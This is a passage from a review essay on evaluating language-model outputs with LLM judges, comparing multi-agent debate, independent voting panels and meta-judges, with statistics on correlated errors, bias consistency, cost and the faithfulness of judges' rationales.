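Debate raised both judges' averages, but ChatGPT got worse on naturalness and coherence, and GPT-4 got worse on groundedness, meaning how well a reply uses the facts supplied with the conversation. Nearly all of GPT-4's average gain comes from naturalness, because its gains and loss on the other three qualities almost cancel out.

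### How strong the evidence is

The percentages published in *ChatEval* are enough for a simple significance test, though the calculation below is not from the paper. With debate, ChatGPT gained five of the 80 questions, going from 43 (53.8%) to 48 (60.0%), and GPT-4 gained two, going from 49 to 51.

An exact paired test uses only the questions on which debate turned a wrong verdict into a right one or the reverse. If debate had no real effect, each such change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The case most favourable to debate is that it never reversed a correct verdict, so that ChatGPT had five changes, all for the better, and GPT-4 had two. The probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

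ChatGPT: p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

GPT-4: p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.50

Neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, even on this generous assumption. If debate corrected six of ChatGPT's verdicts and introduced one new error, the net gain would still be five, but p would be about 0.13. For GPT-4, p would fall below 0.05 only with at least six corrections and no new errors. At its observed rate of improvement, six corrections would take 240 questions.

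The five runs in the 2024 version don't remove this problem. Their scores vary by only about one point, but they all use the same 80 questions, so they can't show whether the gain would carry over to new ones. The finding about personas has the same weakness, because the difference between diverse and identical personas is again five questions. All four models improved with debate, so a real benefit is plausible, but the test was too small to establish it.

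In the most quoted result, Chan and colleagues report that ChatEval with GPT-4 improved the average correlation on Topical-Chat by 0.096, or 16.3%. That gain is over G-Eval, the scoring prompt that was also the baseline for CheckEval. But a single GPT-4 agent with ChatEval's own prompt scored 0.070 above G-Eval, so debate added only 0.026, or about 4%. With ChatGPT, debate averaged 0.552, below the 0.585 reported for G-Eval with a similar model. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field, nonetheless presents a gain of "roughly 10-16%" as the benefit of debate over a single agent, and as a sign that agents correct one another's biases.

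### Adding a devil's advocate

ChatEval's agents may simply agree with one another. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) tries to prevent this by making one agent object. A Scorer scores the text on one quality, such as coherence. A Critic, told to "criticize the score as much as possible", responds, and the Scorer reconsiders. They repeat this until the Critic reports no issue or they reach the round limit, and the Scorer's last score is final. A third agent, the Commander, passes messages between them and keeps a record of them.

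With GPT-4, the method reached an average rank correlation of 0.597 on the SummEval summaries, compared with 0.533 for G-Eval, and 0.729 on the Topical-Chat conversations, compared with 0.623. A version with the same three agents but a neutral Critic scored 0.507 on summaries, below G-Eval, and 0.649 on conversations. So the extra agents did little by themselves, and instructing the Critic to object added 0.08 to 0.09. Harsher critics also did better than mild ones. Additional rounds helped up to the fourth, but scores fell slightly with a fifth.

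Kim and colleagues also reran ChatEval with GPT-4 on Topical-Chat and got an average of 0.653, while Chan and colleagues had reported 0.684. This gap of 0.031 is larger than the 0.026 that debate added in the original test. Kim and colleagues' figure for G-Eval was also 0.035 higher than the one Chan and colleagues had used. Because of such differences, which could come from model versions or small changes to prompts, it is unsafe to compare gains across papers.

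An agent that only finds fault may push scores down. *CourtEval* (2025) adds a Defender to argue for the original score before the first agent reconsiders it, and reports better results than earlier methods on the same two datasets. But if those tests use rank correlation, as *DEBATE* does, they would not show a general drop in scores, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the texts.

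### Different models as peers

Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) therefore has different models discuss the same pair of answers. Each model first writes its own review and chooses an answer, following a prompt to check for unsupported information, relevance to the question, and coherence. The two models then take up to four turns in total, and each can see both reviews and the discussion so far.

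The main test had 140 questions from web forums, with expert judgments of which answer was better. GPT-4 alone agreed with the experts on 72.9% of the questions, and Claude alone on 67.1%. After discussion, the pair agreed with the experts on 74.3% when GPT-4 spoke first and 72.9% when Claude did. This is a clear improvement over Claude alone, but a gain of at most two questions over GPT-4 alone, which a developer could simply have used.

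The same study casts doubt on whether the models need to be different. When GPT-4 discussed the answers with a copy of itself set to give more varied output, agreement reached 77.9%, higher than for any mixed pair under the same conditions. The copy, the better of the two participants, had scored 75.7% alone, so discussion again added agreement on about three questions.

There is better evidence that discussion reduces own-family bias. On questions where one answer came from a person and the other from GPT-3, people preferred GPT-3's answer about 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred it 72% of the time before discussion and 62% afterwards. Claude went from 64% to 60%, and GPT-4 from 56% to 59%. All three moved closer to the human rate, though they didn't necessarily pick the same answers as people.

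Speaking order also affected the outcome. A model that spoke first changed its choice much less often than one that spoke second, and GPT-4 never changed its choice when it spoke first. GPT-4 also kept its view in 174 discussions, compared with 94 for Claude and 76 for GPT-3.5. This firmness helps when the firmer model is the better judge, as it usually was here, but a firmer model may not be more accurate.

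*PRD* also includes a ranking method without discussion, in which models judge one another's answers and better answerers get more say. All reviewers start with equal weight. A program then calculates

score of model c = Σ αᵣWᵣ(c)

where Wᵣ(c) is the share of comparisons that reviewer r awards to model c, and αᵣ is the reviewer's weight. It rescales the scores, uses them as the new weights and repeats the calculation until they settle. The weakest model ends up with no weight. This kept GPT-4 from inflating its own rating. As the only judge, GPT-4 gave itself 1282 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, while human judgments gave it 1236 and the weighted group 1213. The method assumes that models that write good answers also judge well.

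### Personas drawn from documents

ChatEval's researchers invented its personas, and another team might give "the critic" different concerns. *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives personas from documents instead. Its system, MAJ-EVAL, has a model read research papers about the task and list the groups of people involved, what each group cares about, and the supporting passage. For questions about children's storybooks, the model found in one paper that parents want questions to encourage curiosity rather than recall of facts. The model then merges similar groups and writes a persona for each concern, with a profession, character traits and social relationships.

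Agents from the same group, such as several teachers, first score the text separately. They then debate, with a coordinator choosing who speaks next, until none has more to add. The system averages the final scores. People still influence the result by choosing the documents. These tests used three papers for the storybooks and two for medical summaries.

The table shows the rank correlation with experts' overall ratings of 70 question-and-answer pairs for storybooks and 102 medical summaries.

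| Judge model | Task | G-Eval | ChatEval | MAJ-EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Storybooks | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Medical | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | Storybooks | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | Medical | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

MAJ-EVAL has the highest figure in every row, but the samples are small. With 70 items, a correlation of 0.47 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.64. ChatEval did worse than G-Eval, which needs only one agent, in three of the four rows. With GPT-4, it beat G-Eval on storybooks but lost on medical summaries. Diverse personas therefore don't guarantee improvement, at least when they have little to do with the task.

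Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the detailed personas with one-line roles, such as "You are a preschool teacher who often reads books to your students". On storybooks, Claude's correlation fell only from 0.47 to 0.43. On medical summaries, it fell from 0.39–0.40 to 0.30, below G-Eval's. Detail seems to matter more when the model can infer little from a role's name about what experts look for. Personas can also distract the model from ordinary qualities. On grammar, MAJ-EVAL with Claude had a correlation of 0.14 with the experts, compared with 0.32 for the old word-overlap metric ROUGE.

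Correlation with the experts rose after debate in 15 of 20 groups of agents. In one group where it fell, the agents playing language researchers had begun to consider vocabulary richness and other points that the experts had not been rating. Scores could improve without the agents converging. Agreement among the agents rose in all 11 Claude groups but fell in eight of the nine Qwen groups, even though Qwen's average correlation with the experts increased on both tasks.

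### A larger test of opposed roles

Agents can also do the reverse and converge on scores that people would not give. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied this using 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval, far more material than the FairEval test of ChatEval. They used six small and medium-sized judge models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. In the main set-up, a strict and a lenient agent score each text from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They read each other's scores and reasons and revise their own four times, and a program averages the final scores.

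The table gives averages over the six models. Error is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance from the human score and gives extra weight to large differences.

| Set-up | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 3.486 | – | – | 4.285 |
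| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Debate, neutral roles | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
| The same, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |

The single judge did best on both tasks. Strict and lenient agents didn't balance each other, because the final scores fell well below the midpoint between the scores each role gave on its own. Passing on only the reasons, without the scores, made the results worse, so the agents weren't simply copying each other's scores. When the two roles were given to different models, no pair had a lower error than the best single judge, Gemma 3 27B.

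Song and colleagues blame the opposed roles more than the discussion, since two neutral agents came close to the single judge. That explanation fits the scoring errors better than the drop in ranking accuracy. The strict judge alone scored essays far too low but ranked them almost as well as the single judge did. Discussion itself seems to have made the essay rankings somewhat worse, since the rank correlation fell from 0.504 with the single judge to 0.451 in the neutral debate, which is two thirds of the drop in the strict–lenient debate. On summaries, the drop in the neutral debate was only about a fifth of the drop in the strict–lenient debate.

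The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the drop in scores. When revising essay scores, the strict agent "may raise" a score that was too harsh, while the lenient agent is told to lower any score it gave without evidence. The instructions for summaries are more balanced, and there the strict–lenient debate lowered the mean score by only 0.10, compared with 0.45 for essays.

These results don't directly contradict *DEBATE*, although both studies used SummEval. In *DEBATE*, the Critic never gives a score and only the Scorer's number counts, whereas the strict agent's score made up half of the average in the 2026 test. The studies also used different models, and Song and colleagues built a simple debate of their own without rerunning ChatEval or DEBATE. Like *DEBATE*, *MADRAG* (2026), a method for scoring essays, separates arguing from scoring. Its Skeptic may only list weaknesses,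 and a separate Judge decides on the score after seeing a sample essay for every point on the scale. Those samples give the Judge a fixed standard, which should make it harder for a one-sided critic to lower the scores.

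## Independent votes compared with discussion

A debate collects several verdicts on the same item and also lets the agents respond to one another. Collecting verdicts can raise accuracy by itself, and part of ChatEval's gain appeared when its agents voted without discussion. To find out what discussion adds, researchers have to compare a debate with a panel, in which several judges decide separately and a program takes a vote or an average.

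### What a majority vote can gain

Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three judges are right, or if exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen in three ways. The probability is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no judge does better than 70%. With nine such judges, it is right 90.1% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as their number grows. If each is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. Three judges that are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only 35.2% of the time.

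Language models learn from similar data, so their mistakes are probably correlated. Suppose the three 70% judges always give the same verdict on half of the items and judge independently on the other half. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.5, and the majority is right on 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of items. Voting therefore adds 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, half of the 8.4 it would add if the judges were fully independent.

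A formula from survey statistics converts such a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. If each of n votes has variance v, and every pair of votes has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8 independent votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, and it describes how much the average fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. It is still a useful warning against counting correlated judges as independent votes.

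### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests. Three of the tests concern inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI it picks the more likely of two explanations. Each item in these three tests has labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counts as an error if it differs from the majority label. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, and there is a fixed answer key.

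| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer can't know which judge is best without human labels. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so voting was 4.5 points more accurate than picking a judge at random. But five judges supplied nearly all of the panel's independent information.

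Models from different companies still made correlated errors. On MNLI, the error correlation was about 0.39 for two models from different companies, compared with 0.44 for two from the same company. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason before answering raised the mean correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the effect, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

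Enlarging the panel further changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three inference datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on what the panel is for. When they compared how the models' votes split with how people's votes split, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked 15th or lower in accuracy but whose errors overlapped less with the others'. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

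The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. These percentages are not values of r, because they exclude questions that at least one model answered correctly, but they do show that the overlap isn't limited to a few judges.

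Kim and colleagues then treated one model as the judge and used its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A panel whose members make the same mistakes would have the same problem.

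### What panels have added in practice

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed an early panel of this kind, called PoLL. According to Kohli, its panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges across six datasets. Kohli sees no conflict with the newer findings, because a panel can do better than the average judge by cancelling out individual quirks and still do worse than the best one.

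In later tests, panels have gained little over the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best small models. The best panel reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Every debate in the study scored 0.69% to 3.29% below its strongest participant working alone. Voting can do even worse in question answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

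The *SLR-Eval* benchmark (2026) provides a more recent test of judging. AI agents look for flaws in software design proposals and suggest changes, and judges decide whether each response meets each of a list of criteria drawn from expert reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every response three times, giving nine verdicts per criterion. To check these verdicts, two people independently judged 852 criteria across 28 responses.

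On average, a single model judgment matched the first human reviewer on 91.3% of the criteria and the second on 88.5%. The majority vote of nine judgments matched them on 92.4% and 89.7%. The two reviewers matched each other on 89.6%, so a single judgment matched a reviewer about as often as the other reviewer did.

Voting increased agreement by only about ten criteria per reviewer, but the possible gain was also limited. The two reviewers disagreed on 89 criteria, where no verdict can match both, so average agreement cannot exceed 94.8%. A single judgment averages 89.9% and the panel 91.1%, so the eight extra judgments closed about a quarter of the gap to that maximum.

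On the 763 criteria where the two people agreed, the panel's verdict still differed from theirs 32 times, and every time it withheld credit that both people had given. If the errors were random, some would have gone the other way. The judges' prompt says that partial coverage earns no credit, and the models may have applied this rule more strictly than the people did, a tendency that voting can't correct when most of the judges share it.

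### The case against discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether discussion improves on an immediate vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, medicine, logic and other subjects. In the voting condition, a program took the most common first answer. In the debate conditions, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the vote. The debates also differed in which copies' answers each copy could read.

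The table gives average accuracy. "Best debate" is the most accurate of the nine debate conditions, and choosing it this way favours debate. The columns that exclude arithmetic are recalculated from the published figures.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
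| Best debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Immediate vote | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

Voting beat debate with both models, but Qwen's margin came entirely from arithmetic. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly and the vote 99%, probably because agents that got a sum wrong rarely gave the same wrong answer. After two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses, accuracy fell to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's best debate and its vote were about equally accurate.

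Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model and agents with different personas. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate scored within 0.4 points of each other on both benchmarks tested. Agents with personas such as a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions by debating and 82.4% by voting, a difference of about five questions. On school mathematics, a group that included a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 89.0% in the best debate.

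Only one of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, resembles judging. It contains paired chatbot replies labelled with people's preferences, and some debates beat the vote on it. Llama's best debate agreed with people 54.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for its vote. Qwen's figures were 50.7% and 48.7%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these small models could hardly do the task, and their results provide little evidence about debate between capable judges.

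### Why beliefs may not improve on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. They represent each agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent with 6 balls for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. The debate then proceeds as follows.

1. Five agents with identical urns each draw an answer. On average, three of the five answers are correct.
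2. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each.
3. The agent's urn now holds 15 balls, of which 6 + 3 = 9 are correct on average. The expected share of correct balls is 9/15 = 0.6, the same as before.

If all five answers in a debate are correct, the share rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if only one is correct, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. These changes cancel out on average. The same holds in every later round, because the expected share of correct answers that an agent reads equals the share already in its urn. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale.

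With enough independent voters, a vote turns a small advantage for the correct answer into a large one. Debate can weaken this effect. After reading the same answers, the agents have more similar beliefs, so they count as fewer independent voters, while each is no more likely to be right. In this model, a vote after the debate is therefore less accurate on average than a vote before it. As the model predicts, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round in the experiments.

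The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, and that every answer carries the same weight, whether the agent was sure or guessing. The basic result also requires an agent's belief in the correct answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, although Choi and colleagues extend the result to a more general case. If agents recognise good arguments, the expected share of correct answers can rise.

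Most replies change one of these assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident answers, so expected accuracy rises with each round if confidence correlates with correctness. It also starts the debate with more varied answers, which improves the initial chance of success without changing what happens afterwards. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents evaluate the responses they read as well as counting them, and training teaches them to favour correct ones.

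*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a second proof, from 2025, in which Hu and colleagues showed that debate can outperform a majority vote under certain conditions. Their proof models agents as inferring an underlying concept from one another's responses. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents update their beliefs. Which assumptions fit better may depend on the language model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate compared with voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently.

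Choi and colleagues tried to bias debate toward correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average accuracy in two-round debates from about 73% to 76%, but a vote without any debate reached 76.9%. A version that used the answer key to protect correct answers from revision reached about 83%. Debate therefore produces correct answers that a vote misses, but agents without the key abandon many of them.

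These replies don't settle whether debate helps judges. An agent checking a calculation can look for a specific flawed step, but when people's preferences set the standard, a well-argued objection to a response may be about something most people don't care about.

### What debate does to biases

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied judging directly, but measured the stability of verdicts instead of their agreement with people. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, a collection based on user feedback. For each pair, they obtained a verdict, changed the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect it, and obtained another. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. They tested four biases:

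- **Position bias:** they reversed the order of the answers.
- **Verbosity bias:** they replaced one answer with a longer version of similar quality.
- **Bandwagon bias:** they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- **Chain-of-thought bias:** they asked the judge to reason through the task before assessing the answers.

In the debates, a judge scored both answers, and a critic responded with objections and its own scores. The judge could then revise its verdict. This exchange took place three times, and the judge's last scores decided the winner, with equal scores counting as a tie. Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of judge and critic, drawn from R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

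They compared debate with a meta-judge, a model that reads the verdicts and reasons of two to four judges. The judges never exchange comments. In "select" mode, the meta-judge picks one judgment, whose verdict becomes final. In "conclude" mode, it writes a new judgment based on all of them.

The first round of debate lowered consistency in all 72 comparisons, across every pairing, every bias and both datasets. With R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as the judge on MT-Bench, one round lowered position consistency from 0.772 to 0.754 with Llama as the critic, 0.696 with a copy of the judge, 0.621 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.594 with DeepSeek-V3. The average drop over all pairings and biases was about eight percentage points. It was largest for the chain-of-thought change, at about 11 points, and smallest for the bandwagon statement, at about four. Two more rounds neither reversed the drop nor significantly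 increased it.

Meta-judges did much better. The next table averages the published consistency rates for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In the debate column, each model debates a copy of itself for three rounds, and in the meta-judge columns, each model reads judgments from all four.

| Dataset and bias | Single judge | Debate | Meta-judge, select | Meta-judge, conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
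| MT-Bench, position | 80.9% | 69.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, verbosity | 72.7% | 65.3% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
| MT-Bench, bandwagon | 75.9% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| MT-Bench, chain of thought | 84.6% | 73.2% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| CALM, position | 80.8% | 68.7% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| CALM, verbosity | 76.0% | 67.3% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| CALM, bandwagon | 73.2% | 68.5% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| CALM, chain of thought | 85.9% | 73.4% | 87.2% | 83.9% |

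Across all the combinations Ma and colleagues tried, meta-judges were 1.4 points less consistent than single judges, mainly because of pools of two judges. With three or four judges, the overall difference was no longer significant, and a meta-judge that wrote its own verdict from four judgments was significantly more consistent than single judges when the answers swapped positions. Meta-judges that selected an existing judgment did not differ significantly overall from those that wrote a new one.

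Ma and colleagues also tried debate with a critic that can't have position bias. The critic used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench reached 0.831 after three rounds, compared with 0.793 alone and 0.648 when it debated itself. Llama reached 0.821, about the same as its 0.814 alone, but on CALM it stayed below its single-judge figure. The PINE critic therefore avoided most of the harm from debate but didn't always improve on a single judge.

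Adding PINE to a meta-judge's pool had little effect. Meta-judges selected its judgment less often than they would have by chance, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the meta-judges preferred judgments with more compelling explanations. PINE also ran on an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, whose judgments may have been worse.

The study doesn't establish that debate in general makes judges more biased, because its prompts encouraged the critic to reach a different verdict from the judge and required it to find fault with earlier evaluations. If the judge accepts these objections on some pairs and not on others, its verdicts become less stable even if it has no preference for either position. A critic free to agree with the judge might do less harm. In *PRD*, where the prompts didn't assign a critic's role, discussion brought the models' preference for GPT-3's answers closer to the human rate.

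Lower consistency may also be partly noise. A debate has more steps than a single judgment, and a small change in one comment can affect all the later ones. Suppose a debate with the same prompt reaches its usual verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict 10%. Two runs will then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, even without any bias. Ma and colleagues used a very low temperature to reduce randomness, but a longer process can still magnify small differences in wording. Separating bias from noise would require running each unchanged debate twice and comparing the consistency between those runs with the consistency after the prompt changes.

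A change of verdict after careful reasoning may correct a mistake, so the results are better evidence that this form of debate makes verdicts unstable than that it makes them wrong.

### What each verdict costs

The number of model calls is a rough measure of cost. The table counts the calls needed to judge the answers in one order. Calls that depend on earlier ones must wait for those to finish, which slows the process.

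| Set-up | Calls per verdict | Calls that depend on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 0 |
| Panel of three | 3 | 0 |
| Panel of nine | 9 | 0 |
| Four judges and a meta-judge | 5 | 1 |
| Judge and critic, one round | 3 | 2 |
| Judge and critic, three rounds | 7 | 6 |
| Five agents, two rounds after their first answers | 15 | 10 |

Debate calls are also longer, because each one includes the discussion so far. Suppose the question, answers and instructions take up 1,500 tokens (the word pieces that models process) and each comment takes up 300. Seven independent judges read 10,500 tokens in total. A judge and critic that make seven calls between them read the same material plus 21 copies of earlier comments, for a total of 16,800 tokens.

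Debates can use far more tokens than a single agent without answering questions much more accurately. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a single agent generated about 550 tokens per question on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and was right 90.8% of the time. Debates with three to seven agents generated between 1,369 and 3,214 tokens and scored between 90.8% and 92.6%. On CUAD, a test about legal contracts, the single agent scored 83.4% and the debates about 80%.

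A panel can also be worth running because disagreement among its judges helps to identify doubtful verdicts. On MNLI, Kohli found that a nine-judge panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous, but on only 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and have people review the rest, although about one unanimous verdict in eleven would still be wrong.

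Resolving the split cases automatically is harder. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) studied debates among three different models and found that the minority was right in roughly a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. A small classifier, trained on the debate records to decide when to overturn the majority, was correct in 81% of its reversals. When a language model made that decision instead, it chose more of the correct minority answers but overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

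## What verifying a rationale requires, and why free text resists it

A developer who sends a panel's split decisions to a human reviewer will usually send the judges' rationales too. The reviewer has to decide what to check, because a rationale can be right in some respects and wrong in others.

### Four questions about a rationale

In the earlier example, a user wanted the seasons explained to a ten-year-old in at most two sentences. Answer A gave a wrong cause in simple words, and answer B gave the right cause in three technical sentences. If a judge prefers B and writes down why, a reader can ask four separate questions:

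- Are the stated reasons true?
- Do they support the verdict?
- Did they produce the verdict? (This is the question of faithfulness.)
- Are they the reasons a competent person would give?

The table applies all of these except faithfulness to four possible reasons.

| Reason for preferring B | True? | Supports the verdict? | Would a competent person give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives the right cause and A a wrong one | Yes | Yes, if correctness matters more than style | Yes |
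| If A were right, both hemispheres would have summer at once | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps |
| B states the tilt of the Earth's axis in degrees | Yes | No, a child doesn't need the figure | No |
| A has more than two sentences | No | It would if it were true | No |

The point about the hemispheres refutes answer A, but many good teachers wouldn't think of it. A reviewer who compared the judge's reasons with a list of teachers' reasons might therefore mark down a sound argument. A judge can also reach the same verdicts as people while missing most of their reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), even the strongest models recovered under 40% of the reasons people gave.

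The table has no column for faithfulness because reading a rationale can't show whether it is faithful. A judge that always picks the second answer, B, could still write that B gives the right cause. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject human-written reasons as a standard for faithfulness, because such reasons describe what the model should have done. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), likewise distinguishes an accurate account of the model's decision from a good argument for the right answer.

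*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin et al., 2024) measured separately whether a model's rationales match human ones and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on. In one example, a model has to say whether "There are ten children playing" contradicts a sentence about five children playing soccer. People marked "five" and "ten" as the decisive words, while Llama-3-8B marked "children" and "playing". Despite this mismatch, the model may still have relied on the words it marked. To test for this, the researchers hid the words a model had marked and checked whether its answer changed. This test suits rationales that consist of words from the input, but a free-form comment such as "B is clearer" doesn't identify any words to hide.

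Plausibility is separate from all four questions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes it as a rationale's power to convince a reader, whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. This is most dangerous when someone relies on the explanation as a record of the decision, as a court might when using a model to predict whether an offender will reoffend.

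Some evidence suggests that plausibility influences which answers people prefer. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, had three language models and three of the researchers score answers on 12 attributes, then tested which scores best predicted human preferences. On 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, plausibility was among the five strongest predictors whichever scorer they used. On 80 MT-Bench questions, it was in the top five only with GPT-4o's scores. Correctness was in the top five every time. Since correct answers also tend to sound right, these results can't show how much plausibility adds by itself.

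### A published debate about stress

Chan and colleagues published part of a ChatEval debate about two answers to a question on the most effective ways to deal with stress. Assistant 1 gives seven tips in 135 words, and Assistant 2 gives eight in 210. Three agents, named Alice, Bob and Carol, discuss which is better.

Alice first lists what the two answers share: exercise, relaxation techniques, sleep, a healthy diet, connecting with others, time management and professional help. Both answers do include all seven. Alice then leans towards Assistant 2 because it "went a step further" by mentioning mindfulness, social support, and techniques such as progressive muscle relaxation, aromatherapy and massage.

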